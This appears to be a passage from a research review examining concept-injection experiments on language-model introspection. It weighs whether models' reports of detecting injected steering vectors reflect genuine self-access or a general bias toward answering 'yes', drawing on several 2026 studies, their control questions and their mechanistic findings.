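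A bare "yes" can be weak evidence that a model has detected an injected concept. Lindsey also tried a simpler prompt, asking Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. Injection raised affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies contained a hint of the injected concept.

### A general shift in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made the comparison in log-odds. They injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the words of a single sentence, trying 40 combinations of layer and strength, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Without an injection, the log-odds of "YES" were −3.96, a probability of about 2%.

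The model initially appeared to detect the strongest injection in the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But this figure counted any rise in the log-odds of "YES" above their starting value as a detection, even if the model would still have written "NO". The log-odds rose by 3.19 on average, to −0.77, which still favours "NO".

The researchers then injected the same vectors while asking factual questions whose answer was "no". The log-odds of "YES" rose by 3.22, slightly more than on the detection question. Across the 40 combinations, the two changes correlated at 0.999 and differed by about 0.01 on average. Injections in later layers lowered both by about 0.4. The apparent detection was therefore a general shift, similar to the constant push in the invented example.

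*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar result. Its control question for the same model was whether it believed that 1+1=3. Scores on the control and detection questions also had a correlation of 0.999, and the paper treats the control's average of about zero as proof that there was no bias towards "Yes". But such a high correlation means the two answers moved together, as they would under a general shift. To rule that out, the paper would have to show that the detection answer moved much further than the control answer.

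Hahami and colleagues also designed two tasks that a model can't solve just by becoming more likely to say "YES". In one, they injected a vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which sentence had the stronger injection, "1" or "2". They repeated each trial with the strengths swapped and subtracted the preference for "1" or "2" that the model showed without any injection. The model answered correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other task, it had to say which of ten sentences contained the injection, and it answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

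Both abilities appeared only when the injection was in the early layers. They show that a model can use information about the disturbance when it answers, even if its "YES" is uninformative. It is less clear whether this is introspection, because the disturbed sentence may simply attract more attention within the network. That could make the model more likely to give that sentence's number without representing an injected thought.

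### Control questions closer to the original

An injection might also bias a model towards "yes" only when the prompt is about strange experiments on models, and ordinary factual questions would not reveal this. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked for such a bias in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using vectors for 821 concepts.

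When the researchers made an injection, 4% to 54% of Qwen's coherent replies and 4% to 32% of Llama's reported it, depending on the layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but the researchers ran only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With so few trials, a model could have a false-positive rate of several percent and still produce no false positives.

On most of 20 factual and personal questions, injection rarely produced a "yes". The researchers then kept the experiment's framing but changed the question. In one version, the model read a transcript and had to say whether another model had received an injection. It had no evidence about the other model, so a "yes" had to come from a bias.

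In many layers, injection made the model say "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that claims of detection in those layers reflect a bias specific to this kind of prompt. They concentrated on the layers where the model made the claim more often about itself. Even there, Qwen sometimes affirmed plainly false statements. With a strong injection in one of these layers, it said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims.

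Lederman and Mahowald found a weakness in their own comparison between the two models in the prompt. The transcript made the prompt about another model much longer than the original. When they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, claims of detection in the early layers fell to a similar level, so length might explain the gap. With a short prompt about another model, the "yes" rate rose considerably but often stayed below the rate for the model itself. They became less confident that the gap reflects direct access to internal states.

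These controls suggest that a bias towards "yes" explains the results in some layers and part of them in others. In the best layers, a difference between two rates of "yes" remains, and its size depends on which false question the evaluator uses for comparison.

### Injecting only in an earlier turn

In Lindsey's experiment, the vector was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) switched the vector off before asking the question. They added it to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processed the first message and a fixed, empty reply. They then asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, and measured the probability of "yes" as the next token.

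With a plain prompt, injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the first message also included a text explaining how models could access their earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The vector couldn't act directly on the answer, so the effect had to come from what the network had stored about the earlier turn. A general bias is still possible, because the stored activations could also have pushed later answers towards "yes".

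The researchers tested this with four kinds of control question. The answers to questions with an obvious "yes" or "no" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. As the invented example showed, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is about 4.4 in log-odds, which would take an answer that starts at 0.001% only to about 0.08%.

Questions of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are more informative. The model was close to evenly divided on these, so a constant push of 4.4 would have raised "yes" to about 99%, but the answers moved by at most 8 points. Answers to questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they moved more than answers to the introspection question. Injection can therefore affect other answers when the model is unsure of the facts.

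Shrinkage remains possible, since it wouldn't move an evenly divided answer. A blog post about an earlier form of the experiment, by vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, gives the small probabilities needed to check. These are the results for the concept "cat", with the log-odds added:

| Question | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.757% | 53.125% | −4.9 to +0.1 |
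| Unrelated, answer "no" | 0.001% | 0.005% | −11.5 to −9.9 |

Injection had some general effect, since it raised the log-odds of "yes" on the unrelated questions by about 1.6, even though the percentages look unchanged. The same rise on the detection question would increase "yes" from 0.8% to about 4%, and shrinking the log-odds in the same proportion as on the unrelated questions would increase it to only about 1.5%. The published figures are rounded averages, so the rise could have been between 1.1 and 2.4, but even 2.4 is less than half of the 5.0 rise on the detection question. For this concept and prompt, neither a uniform rise nor a proportional shrinkage in log-odds explains the result.

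The answers depended heavily on the wording. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question and background text. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, ranged from about chance to 84%. The best combination paired meaningless filler as background text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". The researchers acknowledge that a model could answer this question from the concept's ordinary influence on its processing. In Llama 3.3 70B, the text that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

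### Evidence from inside the network

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the components responsible when a model claims to detect an injection, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. With the standard prompt and two variants, neither Gemma nor Qwen3 235B claimed to detect an injection when there was none. Two other prompts, including one that only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, produced false positives.

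The base version of Gemma claimed detection in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its "yes" didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injections appeared after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse replies. Injection lowered the rate of claimed detections by 11.5 percentage points before that stage and raised it by 9.8 points afterwards. Post-training seems to give models a strong default "No", which removes the false positives. But the yes-shift objection also starts from a strong default "No", so that default can't answer the objection by itself.

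Macar and colleagues tested more directly whether some concept vectors point in a direction that favours "yes". If a single direction were responsible, at most one of two opposite vectors, A minus B and B minus A, should make the model claim a detection. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both vectors did so in 23.3% of pairs. Replacing a concept vector's component along the main direction with that of a rarely detected concept lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%.

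This rules out one fixed "yes" direction as the full explanation, but a disturbance that weakens a confident "No" is still possible, since opposite vectors could both have that effect.

In the proposed mechanism, some components soon after the injection respond to unusual activations in many different directions. They then suppress later components, which the paper calls gates, that normally promote "No". On this account, the injected vector leads to "yes" by removing the support for "No", not by supporting "yes" directly. If the gates supported "No" on every question, suppressing them would still cause a general shift toward "yes". The evidence for introspection therefore depends on how specific the gates are to questions about the model's own state.

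Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection in Gemma from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The low detection rates in ordinary models may therefore partly reflect a trained reluctance to claim internal states. Response bias can lower the measured detection rate by favouring "No", as well as raise it by favouring "Yes".

### Detecting an injection or something unusual

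Even a "yes" that is specific to the detection question may not mean that the model detected an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that the model's state is also unusual in a general way on every injection trial. They therefore added trials that changed only the prompt, with sentences such as "You are obsessed with X."

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both done well on the original task, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. The researchers then added a third possible answer, that the text had been manipulated, and randomised the order of the options. Llama performed near chance and mostly reported an injection, while Qwen strongly preferred the answer that nothing had happened. In some cases, the models seemed to favour one option whatever the researchers had done, as in the ordinary multiple-choice tests.

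Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect sensitivity to anything irregular. They claim only that the original task can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. Their objection also applies to Hahami and colleagues' tasks, because a model could pick out the more disturbed sentence as the odder one.

### What a correct name adds

A shift towards "yes" can't produce the name of a concept, such as "bread". If a model names the right concept far more often than chance, some information about what was injected has reached the answer. Lindsey therefore required the model to name the concept correctly as well as claim to detect it.

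A model could name the injected concept without detecting the injection. A steering vector for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" in any context. If the vector stays active during the reply, a general shift toward "Yes" could produce "Yes, I detect an injected thought about", and ordinary steering could then supply "bread". This could happen even if the model must claim to detect a thought before naming it.

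Lindsey tested a related idea, that the model claims to detect a concept as an excuse to mention it. Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, so it apparently wasn't claiming detection just to mention the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald found several signs that detection and naming are separate. When Qwen claimed detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases, regardless of the injected concept. Correct names came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers switched the vector off before the reply began, claims of detection hardly changed, but mentions of the right concept became much rarer for injections in the middle and later layers. In those layers, many correct names therefore came from steering that continued during the reply.

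*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that combines text and images. The model reported an injection in 61% of trials with a concept vector, 9% with a random vector and none without an injection. It named the concept in 3.3% of trials, while steering alone produced the word in 8.7%. Its "yes" answers depended on the kind of vector, but the concepts it named gave no evidence of introspection.

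To keep the vector from directly favouring the right answer, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched it off and asked the model to give the injected concept's number from a list of nine, which they reordered each time. A vector for "death" can make the word "death" more likely, but it can't consistently favour the correct number, because that number changes with the order. The researchers read the answer from the network's last few layers, where the signal was stronger than in the final output.

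They measured the result in bits of mutual information. The score is zero if the answers are unrelated to the injected concept and log₂ 9, or 3.17, if they identify all nine concepts perfectly. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits, and the prompt with the explanatory text reached 1.05. With the best prompt, the answers were right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

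A preference for "yes" or for a digit can't explain this result. It shows that information about the concept remains after the injection and can guide a choice between options, but not that the model recognises the concept as injected. A remaining trace of "death" could make that option more likely, just as an earlier conversation about death would. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and note that concept identification was most accurate with a prompt under which the model's "yes" or "no" answers detected injections no better than chance.
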